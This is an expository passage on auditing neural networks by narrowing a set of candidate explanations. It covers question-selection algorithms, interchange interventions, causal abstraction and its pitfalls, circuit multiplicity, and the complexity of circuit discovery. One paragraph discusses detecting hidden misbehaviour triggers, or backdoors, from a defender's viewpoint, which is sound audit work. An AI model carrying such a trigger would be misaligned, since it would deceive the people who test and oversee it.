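SampleSy also uses a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, so that it doesn't have to try the questions one by one. The solver looks for an input on which at most t of the sampled programs agree, and SampleSy finds the smallest t for which such an input exists. It determines when to stop by separately checking the whole set of surviving programs, so an unlucky sample leads to extra questions but not to a wrong program.

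The sample can be small. With a sample of 20 programs, SampleSy needed only 3.6% more questions on program-repair problems and 0.5% more on text-editing problems than with a limit of 5,000. This is encouraging for audits where testing each candidate is slow.

A second algorithm, EpsSy, asks even fewer questions by accepting a small chance of error. Another synthesis tool recommends the program it ranks as most likely, and EpsSy looks for questions on which at least about half of the sampled programs disagree with the recommended one. EpsSy stops when a recommended program has answered five such questions correctly, or when nearly all the sampled programs are equivalent. If the recommended program answers one incorrectly, EpsSy gets a new recommendation and restarts the count.

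EpsSy considers both how many programs disagree with the recommended one on an input and how many programs each possible answer would exclude. Suppose the sample is p1, p2, p4, p5, p7 and p8, and the recommended program is p7. On (0, −1), p7 outputs −1 and the other five output 0, so this input would show that p7 is wrong if any of those five were correct, but an answer of 0 would leave all five. EpsSy would choose (−1, 1) instead, where p7 disagrees with only three of the others but every possible answer excludes at least three of the six programs.

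The researchers tested both algorithms on 166 problems, 16 in program repair and 150 in text editing. They compared them with a method that picks questions at random from those on which at least two surviving programs disagree:

| | Program repair | Text editing |
|---|---|---|
| Extra questions for random choice, compared with SampleSy | 38.5% | 13.9% |
| Extra questions for random choice, compared with EpsSy | 54.4% | 35.0% |
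| Average questions: random choice | 13.0 | 4.1 |
| Average questions: SampleSy | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| Average questions: EpsSy | 6.5 | 2.9 |

The gap between the averages is larger than the percentages would lead a reader to expect, probably because the percentages average each problem's ratio, while a few long problems dominate the plain averages. On the hardest 30% of problems, random choice needed 117% more questions than SampleSy for program repair and 24.8% more for text editing. EpsSy returned a wrong program in 0.60% of runs.

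Choosing questions carefully helps most when an audit would otherwise be long. For an easy text-editing task, a random question on which the candidates disagree works nearly as well as a carefully chosen one. The experiments used a simulated user who always answered correctly, so they don't show how well the methods work when some answers are wrong.

### Asking where the answer is most uncertain

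Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, use entropy instead of the worst case. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits and equals the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible outcomes. Each program gives a definite answer to each question, so

entropy after the answer = entropy before − entropy of the answer,

where the left-hand side is an average over the possible answers. The best next question is therefore the one whose answer is hardest to predict. With nine equally likely programs, the auditor starts with 3.17 bits of uncertainty. The input (−1, 1) removes 1.39 bits on average, and (0, 5) removes 0.92.

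The two rules agree here but can conflict. Suppose ten candidates are equally likely. One experiment splits them into two groups of five, and another splits them into a group of six and four groups of one. The minimax rule selects the first because it never leaves more than five candidates. The entropy rule selects the second because it gives 1.77 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit for the first. The second also leaves four candidates on average, compared with five. An auditor who can run only a few more experiments might prefer the first, because its worst result leaves fewer candidates to separate.

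Tiwari and colleagues also had to work from samples. When they sampled only the programs the tool ranked highest, it stopped with a wrong program 42 times across 791 tasks. Adding some random programs to the sample reduced this to 3. An auditor who chooses experiments to separate only the most plausible candidates could similarly miss a correct but less plausible one.

A question can also cover a whole class of inputs. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called Socrates that asks multiple-choice questions about how a program should behave in a described situation. In one example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. After she edits one photo, the programs consistent with her edit include ones that blur everyone but Alice, everyone who isn't smiling, everyone who isn't blonde, and everyone who isn't furthest to the left.

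Socrates describes an imaginary photo in which Alice is blonde and smiling but not furthest left, another person is smiling and furthest left but not blonde, and a third is blonde but neither smiling nor furthest left. Each of the four programs leaves a different set of faces unblurred, so Alice's choice identifies a single program.

Barnaby and colleagues score a question by the share of programs it will exclude whatever the answer, which is the quantity minimax uses when all programs are equally likely. They subtract a penalty for questions that are hard to understand. Their system, Socrates, found the right program in every test, while earlier methods failed on up to 36% of the tests.

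A network runs only on specific inputs, so an auditor with a general description of the inputs on which the candidates disagree would have to run the network on many examples that fit the description. The description would still be useful in the audit report, because "The candidates disagree on strings whose brackets balance in number but not in order" is easier to check than a list of 1,000 strings.

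### Finding one disagreement at a time

An older method doesn't need to store the surviving programs or even sample them. Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, combine a constraint solver with an *oracle*, which is anything that supplies the correct output for a given input. Samanta, in *Constraint-based Search, Part II*, lays the method out as a loop:

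1. Find a program that fits all the answers so far.
2. Look for a second program that also fits them, and for an input on which the two programs differ. This is a *distinguishing input*.
3. Get the oracle's output for that input, add it to the evidence and return to the first step.
4. If there is no second program, check whether the remaining one is correct.

One application is understanding deliberately obfuscated malware. An analyst can run such a program but can't easily follow its code, and an auditor has much the same problem with a network. The last step, checking that the remaining program is correct, is needed because the solver's building blocks may not be able to express the right program, in which case the only program left is wrong. This step is harder to transfer to networks because an auditor has no independent way to confirm that a candidate describes a network on every input.

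A distinguishing input is certain to exclude only one program. In the nine-program example, the solver might pick p1 and p7 and return (0, 5), which could leave six programs. Jha and Seshia relate the number of examples that such methods need to the *teaching dimension* of a set of programs. Imagine a teacher who knows the right program and chooses examples to identify it for a learner. The teaching dimension is the number of examples needed for the program that is hardest to teach:

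TD(C) = max over c in C of (length of the shortest list of examples that only c fits).

The nine programs have a teaching dimension of 2. One example identifies p1, and a direct check shows that two well-chosen examples identify each of the others. An auditor still needs three questions in the worst case, because they must choose the questions without knowing which program the network runs. Jha and Seshia prove that the teaching dimension is always a lower bound on the worst-case number of questions. They also cite a result that it can be as large as the number of candidates minus one.

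Hidden triggers are an especially hard case. Suppose one candidate is that the network always behaves normally, and each of the others is that a particular one of the 209 billion eight-letter openings triggers misbehaviour. If the network is normal, each test excludes at most one candidate, so the auditor would have to try every opening. Changing the order doesn't help because every test is equally uninformative, so the auditor needs a different kind of test to do better.

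### From inputs to interventions

No input can separate candidates that are behaviourally equivalent. The exclusive-or function, XOR, is a small example. It outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs a and b is 1, and these two formulas both compute it:

- A: (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- B: (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

Formulas A and B give the same output for all four inputs but calculate different intermediate values. The first intermediate value is "a OR b" in formula A and "a AND NOT b" in formula B.

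The auditor can therefore run the network on the input (1, 1) and set the first intermediate value to what it is on (1, 0). This is an *interchange intervention*, because it swaps in a value from another run. The two candidates predict different outputs. In formula A, "a OR b" is 1 on both inputs, so the output stays 0. In formula B, "a AND NOT b" changes from 0 to 1, so the output becomes 1.

The minimax rule works here unchanged. A question is now an input, a place in the network, and a second input that supplies the new value at that place. The answer is still the network's output. Measurements can also serve as questions, like the gradient measurements that separated Clock from Pizza.

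The choice of intervention still matters, because only six of the 12 ways to swap the first value between two different XOR inputs distinguish the formulas. The modular-addition networks with p = 59 have 3,481 inputs, which allow about 12 million swaps at each place in the network.

This experiment assumes that the auditor knows where the network stores the first intermediate value. Suppose the network runs formula B, but the place the auditor changes holds "b AND NOT a". That value is 0 on both (1, 1) and (1, 0), so the output stays 0 and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the network runs formula A.

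A safer method is to treat each combination of algorithm and mapping as a separate candidate. If the place might hold either of the main intermediate values in each formula, there are four:

| Formula | What the place holds | Output on (1, 1) with the value from (1, 0) | Output on (1, 1) with the value from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a OR b | 0 | 0 |
| A | a AND b | 1 | 1 |
| B | a AND NOT b | 1 | 0 |
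| B | b AND NOT a | 0 | 1 |

The first experiment no longer determines the formula, because either result fits both A and B. But it halves the list of candidates, and the second experiment identifies the one that remains.

An auditor who had fixed the mapping in advance, assuming that the place holds the first intermediate value, would have had no reason to run the second experiment. Both formulas would then predict 0, so the minimax branch rule would never select it. More generally, the rule favours experiments on which the listed candidates disagree and skips those on which they all agree, even though a surprising result there would show that the whole list is wrong. An auditor should therefore also run some experiments for which every candidate predicts the same result.

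The list of four candidates is incomplete, because the place might have nothing to do with the calculation. Both experiments would then give 0, just as they do for formula A with "a OR b". Swapping the value from (1, 0) into a run on (0, 0) separates these two explanations, because the output would be 1 under formula A and 0 if the place is irrelevant. Real networks are harder to audit, because a value may be spread over many activations, and even tiny XOR networks can have many valid mappings.

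### When to stop

The strictest rule is to stop when no permitted question separates any two surviving candidates. SampleSy and Socrates both use this rule. The result depends on which questions the auditor permits. If the auditor permits only ordinary inputs, an audit of the two XOR formulas stops before the first question and both remain candidates, because no ordinary input separates them.

In Ji and colleagues' text-editing problems, the tool could query only the inputs supplied with each problem, about 46 on average and never more than 400. It could therefore finish with programs that disagree on other inputs. Barnaby and colleagues criticize most earlier methods for this. An auditor who reports that no distinguishing experiment remains should also state which experiments were considered.

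The rule also depends on the right algorithm being on the list of candidates. With this rule, the bracket audit would have ended with the counting rule, which turned out to be wrong. Following the chosen questions with a batch of random ones is a sensible precaution, because only random tests count towards the 3/n limit on the error rate.

A looser rule is to stop when the chance of error is small enough. Ji and colleagues assume the right program is drawn from the prior, and define the error rate as the probability that the tool returns a program that differs from it on at least one permitted question. They prove that EpsSy can keep this rate below any chosen level ε if the sample is large enough and the recommended program survives more than log₁.₅(2β/ε) challenges, where β is the largest number of questions that EpsSy might need. For ε = 5% and β = 20, the program must survive 17 challenges.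 Their experiments used five, so the proof does not guarantee the 0.60% error rate they measured on those problems.

Even a guaranteed error rate is an average over the prior. Suppose an auditor believes there is a 2% chance that a network has a hidden trigger and accepts a 5% chance of error. The auditor could declare the network normal without running any tests and still meet the 5% limit, but the audit would be worthless because it could never detect a trigger. For a rare and serious fault, the auditor should set a separate limit on the probability of missing the fault when it is present.

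Tiwari and colleagues' experiments show that stopping early can leave the tool with a wrong program. In their practical version, the tool stops when the most uncertain input it has checked doesn't separate any of the top-ranked programs. When the tool could check nearly all the inputs, it stopped with a wrong program only 3 times, but 5,082 of its questions were ones its best program already answered correctly. When the tool grouped inputs by what their outputs looked like and checked only a few from each group, those questions fell to 276, but it stopped with a wrong program 193 times.

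Tiwari and colleagues consider the 5,082 questions a drawback because such questions annoy users. An auditor would find them useful, because confirming a correct prediction can still rule out the candidates that predicted something else.

If the results are noisy, the auditor can lower a candidate's probability after a failed prediction instead of ruling the candidate out. Suppose the right candidate predicts a network's yes-or-no output 90% of the time. If two candidates disagree on a test, the result multiplies the odds in favour of the one that predicted it by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Three results in a row that favour the same candidate multiply its odds by 729, provided the errors are independent. The errors may well not be independent, because a network that departs from an algorithm on one input is likely to do so on similar ones. The auditor should therefore repeat the test on inputs that differ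 in other ways.

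## Counting the explanations that survive in very small networks

For a small enough network, an auditor doesn't have to choose which experiments to run, because a computer can test every candidate in every permitted way. Maxime Méloux and colleagues did something close to this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, listed the possible explanations of each network, and kept every one that passed the usual interpretability tests. This seems to be the closest any published study has come to a complete version-space audit.

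They wanted to know whether those tests leave a single explanation. In nearly every network, many survived.

### Two searches of the same network

The "where-then-what" route finds a circuit first and interprets it afterwards:

1. Take part of the network and run it by itself on every input. If its output always matches the full network's, it is a perfect circuit.
2. Give each neuron in the circuit a logical meaning, such as "a OR b". The interpretation is consistent if the neuron's activations fit that meaning on every input.

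The "what-then-where" route starts with the algorithm:

1. List formulas that compute the function.
2. Choose a set of neurons to stand for each intermediate value in a formula. This choice is the mapping.
3. Swap in values from other inputs, and keep the mapping if the network always responds as the formula predicts. The mapping is minimal if no neuron can be left out of it.

A made-up network with two hidden neurons shows how one circuit can have several consistent interpretations. It computes XOR as h₁ − 2h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1):

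| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first neuron has three possible values, and the function it computes depends on which of them we choose to count as "true". It computes OR if both 1 and 2 count as true, and AND if only 2 does. The second neuron computes AND.

Reading both neurons as AND is inconsistent, because both are then false for (0, 0) and for (0, 1), yet the outputs differ. Reading the first neuron as OR and the second as AND is consistent, and gives the formula (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b). One could also call a neuron "true" when its value is low, which turns OR into NOR and AND into NAND. If a single threshold divides each neuron's values into true and false, there are eight readings, four of which are consistent.

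These four readings are one algorithm with different labels. Each hidden neuron doubles the number of readings because its labels can be flipped, so label flips may account for part of a large count.

### How many explanations survived

One XOR network had 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, about 45,500 in total. The other route found 159 perfect minimal mappings in the same network for only two candidate algorithms.

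In a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. The tests eliminated 52 of 56 formulas for XOR. An auditor would therefore have four candidates for the formula, but over a hundred thousand for an explanation that also covered what each neuron does.

Widening the layers from two neurons to five raised the median count from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first route and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first route. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping. The numbers of circuits and interpretations are lower bounds.

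The researchers also trained a larger network on images of two digits and found 3,209 valid circuits in the one part of it they searched, so the result is not limited to XOR.

Training a network on several tasks at once, up to four, lowered the counts. A plausible reason is that a network trained on more tasks has fewer spare neurons, and so fewer alternative places to locate an algorithm. Language models perform many tasks, which might also lower the counts, but they have far more neurons, which could raise them. These experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

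### What a perfect score on swaps means

The algorithm-first route relies on *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if, under some mapping, interventions on the network have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how nearly this holds:

IIA = (swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output) / (swaps tested).

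An IIA of 100% doesn't prove that the network runs the algorithm, because IIA scores the algorithm and the mapping together, and a flexible enough mapping can give a wrong algorithm a perfect score.

In an example from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard), the task is to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the results. A system could instead store two values: whether the first pair matches, and the final answer, which it computes directly from all four objects. It then outputs the stored answer.

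The second system never stores whether the second pair matches, but an observer can deduce it from the two values the system does store, which are whether the first pair matches and the answer. If the answer is yes, the second pair has the same relation as the first, and if the answer is no, it has the opposite relation. So a mapping can define "the second pair matches" as a combination of the two stored values.

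Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no. The auditor swaps in "the first pair doesn't match" from another input. The obvious algorithm predicts that the answer will change to yes, because now neither pair matches. In the real system, changing only the stored value for the first pair wouldn't affect the output. But the mapping also has to keep "the second pair doesn't match" fixed, which it can do only by changing the stored answer to yes. The system then outputs yes, so the obvious algorithm passes the test.

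It passes every other swap for the same reason. The mapping computes the new answer and writes it into the system, which then only outputs it.

### When any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen very generally. They allow any mapping that translates a layer's activations into an equal number of new variables and can be reversed without losing information. To intervene, the researcher translates the activations, replaces some of the new variables, and translates back. If the mapping is otherwise unrestricted, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

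- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite, as with strings of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions matter most because they allow the mapping to be little more than an enormous lookup table. Each input produces its own activations, so the mapping can identify the input from them and look up what the algorithm's variables should be. After the swap, the mapping can pick activations that make the network output whatever the algorithm predicts.

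The made-up XOR network fails the second condition because (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same activations in the hidden layer. The rival formula for XOR uses "a AND NOT b", which differs for those two inputs, and no mapping can recover a difference that the hidden layer doesn't contain. So an auditor can rule out that formula even if any mapping is allowed. But Sutter and colleagues also prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random initial weights almost surely meet the condition, so an auditor of a language model can't count on ruling out formulas this way.

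The theorem shows that a suitable mapping exists, but not that anyone can find it. The researchers therefore trained mappings of increasing power and measured the IIA of each. The simplest used individual neurons. The next used linear mappings, specifically rotations and reflections of the activations, so a variable could be a direction involving many neurons. The most powerful were themselves neural networks.

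They first used the two-pairs task and a three-layer network. With linear mappings, the obvious algorithm fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse, which seemed to show where the network did the comparison. The algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly when the mappings were non-linear, so the fit no longer suggested a location. The most powerful mapping reached an IIA of over 80% even on networks with random weights.

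The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object into a variable and then computes the answer. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of mapping, which is about chance on a yes-or-no task. Further experiments suggested that the mapping network was too small to do better, since the layer seemed to contain the information.

The second set of experiments tested Pythia language models on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The candidate algorithm stores only whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses that to choose the next name. Of the sizes tested, only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet with a non-linear mapping, the algorithm fitted randomly initialised models of every size perfectly. It also fitted, less accurately, the trained models with 31 million and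 70 million parameters, which can't do the task.

A model with random weights that has never been trained on text can't be running an algorithm for identifying people in sentences. An auditor who kept every candidate with a perfect IIA would still have kept that algorithm.

### Limiting the mapping

The obvious response is to restrict the mapping. Linear mappings gave much more sensible results on the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. The linear IIA rose roughly in line with the model's performance, while the most powerful non-linear mapping scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings when there is reason to think that the network stores the relevant variables linearly.

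Allowing only linear mappings assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, which may be false. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in "onion" representations, in which the direction of the activations encodes a symbol and their size encodes its position. An auditor who allowed only linear mappings could eliminate the right algorithm for such a network. Writing in 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores in a non-linear form.

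Linear mappings can also be too permissive. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a mapping can link two unrelated directions in a model. Moving the activations along one direction changes the output, while the other direction only separates the inputs into two groups. Linking them makes it look as if the model uses the second direction to control the first.

They demonstrated this with a false rule in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one ("The woman next to the counter are"). Neither English speakers nor Pythia-1B follow this rule. But Pythia-1B has one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that affects whether the verb is singular, and the mapping joined them. Swapping the supposed variable between sentences then changed the verb as the rule predicts.

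The other example is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. To add 27 and 64, a person adds the units, carries one, and adds the tens. If Llama-3.1-8B did this, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone couldn't produce this effect reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping could, and an auditor using that mapping might have concluded that the model carries the one.

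The researchers then deleted the two dimensions that the mapping used. The model's accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they deleted two random dimensions instead, it averaged 99.12%. This suggests that the model hardly needs the supposed carry variable to add, though it isn't conclusive, since other parts of a model can compensate for a deletion. But the same kind of mapping could also turn the carry signal into changes other than 10, which no sensible addition algorithm would do.

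An auditor could also require a *constructive* abstraction, a stricter kind of causal abstraction in which each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons and no two groups overlap. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable, and this requirement addresses that gap. But trained networks tend to spread information over shared neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that researchers failed to find a constructive abstraction of a network trained on the two-pairs task until they allowed a rotation first. The version space may therefore be empty under a strict definition and contain every candidate algorithm under a lenient one.

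An easy precaution is to repeat the whole search on a copy of the network with random weights. If an algorithm fits the random copy as well as it fits the trained network, the fit is no evidence that training produced that algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly points out that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks, and argues that researchers should test each explanation against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain they are. The random-weights check would expose the non-linear mappings, though perhaps not the false carry variable, because the directions behind it may exist only in the trained model.

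### Choosing the simplest explanation

Another way to get down to one candidate is to prefer the simplest, but Méloux and colleagues find this insufficient. Preferring simplicity can reduce the number of survivors, but it often leaves several candidates equally simple. The 159 mappings they counted in the first XOR network, for example, were already minimal, so a preference for small mappings had been applied before the counting began.

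Geiger, Harding and Icard favour simplicity more. They cite evidence that people and neural networks both tend to learn compact rules. If so, a simple algorithm that fits the observed behaviour is more likely to predict the rest, which is a reason to expect the simplest survivor to be right more often than the others. This reasoning is less helpful for finding a hidden objective, because the simplest candidates tend to leave out rare behaviour.

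### Whether the explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues also question whether uniqueness matters. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control what the network does, and several explanations can do that.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept part of this. They argue that even a contrived mapping gives control, because it specifies exactly which internal changes will produce the effects the algorithm predicts. They therefore count it as an implementation. They do not count it as a good explanation, because people want to know what a system will do in situations nobody has tested, after further training, or on tasks nobody has fully defined.

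Contrived mappings do badly by that standard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its IIA was low. The mapping had apparently learned facts about particular names, whereas a mapping to a real "order of names" variable should work for any names.

An auditor can use this as an elimination test by fitting a mapping on one kind of input, freezing it, and measuring IIA on a clearly different kind. This is stricter than testing on a held-out random sample, because the non-linear mappings did generalise to new sentences that used the same names. It also suits the purpose of an audit, which is mostly to predict behaviour outside the test set.

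By contrast, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that each network has one ideal explanation, consisting of the computations and representations the network learned in training.

This doesn't directly contradict the XOR results, because there may be one correct account of how a network works even though the usual tests can't single it out. If there is, an auditor who finds a large version space needs better tests. If there isn't, more testing may never reduce the set to one, and the auditor should ask whether the remaining candidates differ in any way that matters.

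### Which differences matter to an auditor

Many of the surviving explanations are compatible. Suppose one mapping places "a OR b" in the first layer and another places it in the second. Both can be true, because a network can compute a value and pass it on. Each mapping predicts only what will happen when the auditor changes the neurons in that mapping, so no experiment can decide between them. They conflict only if each mapping also includes the claim that the network stores the value nowhere else.

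The surviving explanations of an XOR network also can't differ on its ordinary behaviour, because it has only four inputs and the researchers tested them all. They can still differ on what would happen if someone damaged the network, trained it further or gave it an input such as 0.5. An auditor can test only a tiny share of a language model's possible inputs, so the surviving explanations might also differ on how it handles ordinary text, which would matter much more.

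Studies have reached mixed conclusions about how much alternative circuits in language models differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used an automatic method to find circuits for copying a sequence, a task in which the model should output D after "A B C D … A B C". They ran the search with tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and with a control sample that mixed tokens according to their frequency. Three runs per condition on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits, which often had different connections.

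The differences seemed to have no effect on what the circuits did. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of circuit performance. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to use two separate rules, and their method detected the difference. An auditor could reasonably treat the 75 circuits as one candidate for each model.

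That conclusion may not hold for rare behaviour, because the tests could reliably detect only differences in accuracy above about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They would not have distinguished two circuits that disagreed on one input in a thousand.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers what happens when someone submits a circuit as evidence, for instance in a safety case, but an equally defensible analysis would have produced a different one. The alternative circuits in that study were not functionally interchangeable, so an auditor has to run alternatives on the same inputs to check whether they are equivalent.

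Differences in location matter most to someone who wants to change the network. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied two-step riddles, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to his uncle, Scar. For each riddle, he chose 12 neurons and overwrote them with their values from the first step alone. In most cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, which is Simba in this example.

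Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each riddle. A few neurons were often enough to change the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident in its original answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation.

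An auditor who found one of these subsets might report it as the place where the model makes the decision. An engineer who then protected or removed only those neurons could miss another subset that has the same effect. The auditor should therefore report both subsets, even if the two explanations predict the same answer to every riddle.

The type of intervention can also decide which explanations survive. In a separate experiment, Yavuz asked a small model for the capitals of countries and set 12 selected neurons to zero. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. This result fits both the hypothesis that the 12 neurons hold information about the country in question and the hypothesis that the model only needs them to be active. Replacing their values with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, because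 the neurons behaved nearly the same way for every question. This second test gave no sign that the neurons carried anything specific to the country, so it removes the first hypothesis from the version space.

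## What stops the method on larger networks, and what can stand in for it

Yavuz could test every subset of the 12 neurons because there are only 4,096 subsets. Each extra neuron doubles that number, so the same search soon becomes impossible. In larger networks, it is also more likely that the right algorithm is missing from the hypothesis space, that every candidate fits only approximately, and that one component does several jobs.

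### Too many circuits to check

If a circuit is any selection of a network's connections, a network with E connections has 2^E possible circuits. A computer that checks a million circuits per second would need about one second for 20 connections, almost two weeks for 40, and about 36,500 years for 60.

The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Each head can use the output of every head in all earlier layers. Each of the 66 pairs of layers has 144 connections, which makes 9,504 connections between heads alone and about 10²⁸⁶¹ possible circuits.

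An auditor will notice this obstacle when the search is still finding new survivors as time runs out. The number found is then only a lower bound, like the circuit counts in the XOR networks.

A cleverer search might avoid checking most of the circuits. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies when such a search can exist for multi-layer perceptrons, in which each layer of neurons feeds only the next. One problem it analyzes is whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input.

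This problem is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. The proof takes a known hard problem, deciding whether a group of people includes k who all know each other, and turns it into a network. The network has one input neuron, one neuron for each person, one for each friendship, and one output neuron. A friendship neuron is active only if both people's neurons are, and the output neuron is active only if at least k(k − 1)/2 friendship neurons are.

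For k = 3, the output needs three friendships, which involve at least three people. Counting the input and output neurons, the circuit needs at least eight neurons. So a working circuit of eight neurons exists only if three people all know each other, and a fast way to find small circuits would also solve the friendship problem quickly. The network has only four layers, so keeping networks shallow doesn't remove the difficulty.

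Adolfi and colleagues classified many such problems, including these:

| What the auditor wants | For one known input | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that gives the right output by itself | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is probably harder |
| The number of such circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| A limited set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
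| A limited set of neurons that overlaps every working circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A working circuit with at least one neuron known to be essential | polynomial time | open |

The second row matters most for a version space, because the number of working circuits is the number of survivors. A #P-complete problem is as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. With version space algebra, a tool could compute this number by adding and multiplying, but there is no such shortcut for circuits in general.

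An auditor can still put an upper limit on the error of a single circuit without knowing how many others survive. The SynGuar formula for the number of tests works with any upper limit on the number of candidates. For the 2⁹⁵⁰⁴ circuits in GPT-2, it gives about 659,000 random inputs. If a circuit matches the model on all of them, however the auditor found that circuit, the auditor can be 95% confident that it differs from the model on at most 1% of inputs drawn the same way. This doesn't show what the other surviving circuits predict.

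### What remains tractable

Some hard problems become manageable when a particular quantity is small. For example, an algorithm might take 2^k × n² steps, where n is the size of the input and k is the number of layers. Computer scientists call such a problem *fixed-parameter tractable*. Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a small working circuit is probably not tractable in this sense, even if the network's depth, its largest weight and the size of the circuit are all small. They also rule out several kinds of approximation, including a fast method that always finds a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

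The last row of the table is more encouraging. A *quasi-minimal* circuit works and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it, though it may also contain unnecessary ones. One can find such a circuit by listing the neurons in any order and imagining them deleted one after another. If the output is right at the start and wrong at the end, some deletion must turn it from right to wrong. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a deletion among 1,000 neurons in about ten runs of the network.

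Adolfi and colleagues think a popular method of automated circuit discovery does something similar. It removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the behaviour hardly changes. This makes it suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, and would explain why its results often contain unnecessary parts and vary with the settings. An auditor who gets a different circuit after changing the order of deletion has found another surviving candidate, which may be worth keeping.

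For a single input, an auditor could also translate the circuit problem into *satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values meets a list of conditions. Programs that solve satisfiability problems often work well in practice, even though the general problem is NP-complete.

All the hardness results concern the worst case. A network built from a friendship puzzle is unlike one trained on text, and trained networks may have some structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. One structure that might help is redundancy. If many circuits produce the same behaviour, a search is more likely to find one, but Adolfi and colleagues point out that each is potentially a competing explanation. The networks in which it is easiest to find a candidate may therefore have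 the largest version spaces.

### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each condition involves three variables. It stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some constant above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a faster algorithm, and the blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), from Computational Complexity, describes OpenAI's.

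The results on circuits still stand because their proofs assume P ≠ NP and, for the results about small parameters, FPT ≠ W[1], rather than ETH. Assuming FPT ≠ W[1] amounts to saying that the friendship problem isn't fixed-parameter tractable in k. The new algorithms take more than polynomial time, so they don't show that P = NP.

The refutation of ETH doesn't contradict FPT ≠ W[1], but it somewhat weakens the case for it, because ETH would have implied it. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) uses this assumption to recover some of the results that had depended on ETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weaker relative of ETH, which is still plausible, could also support many of them.

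The new algorithms won't make circuit searches faster in practice either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm does an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store an input large enough to benefit.

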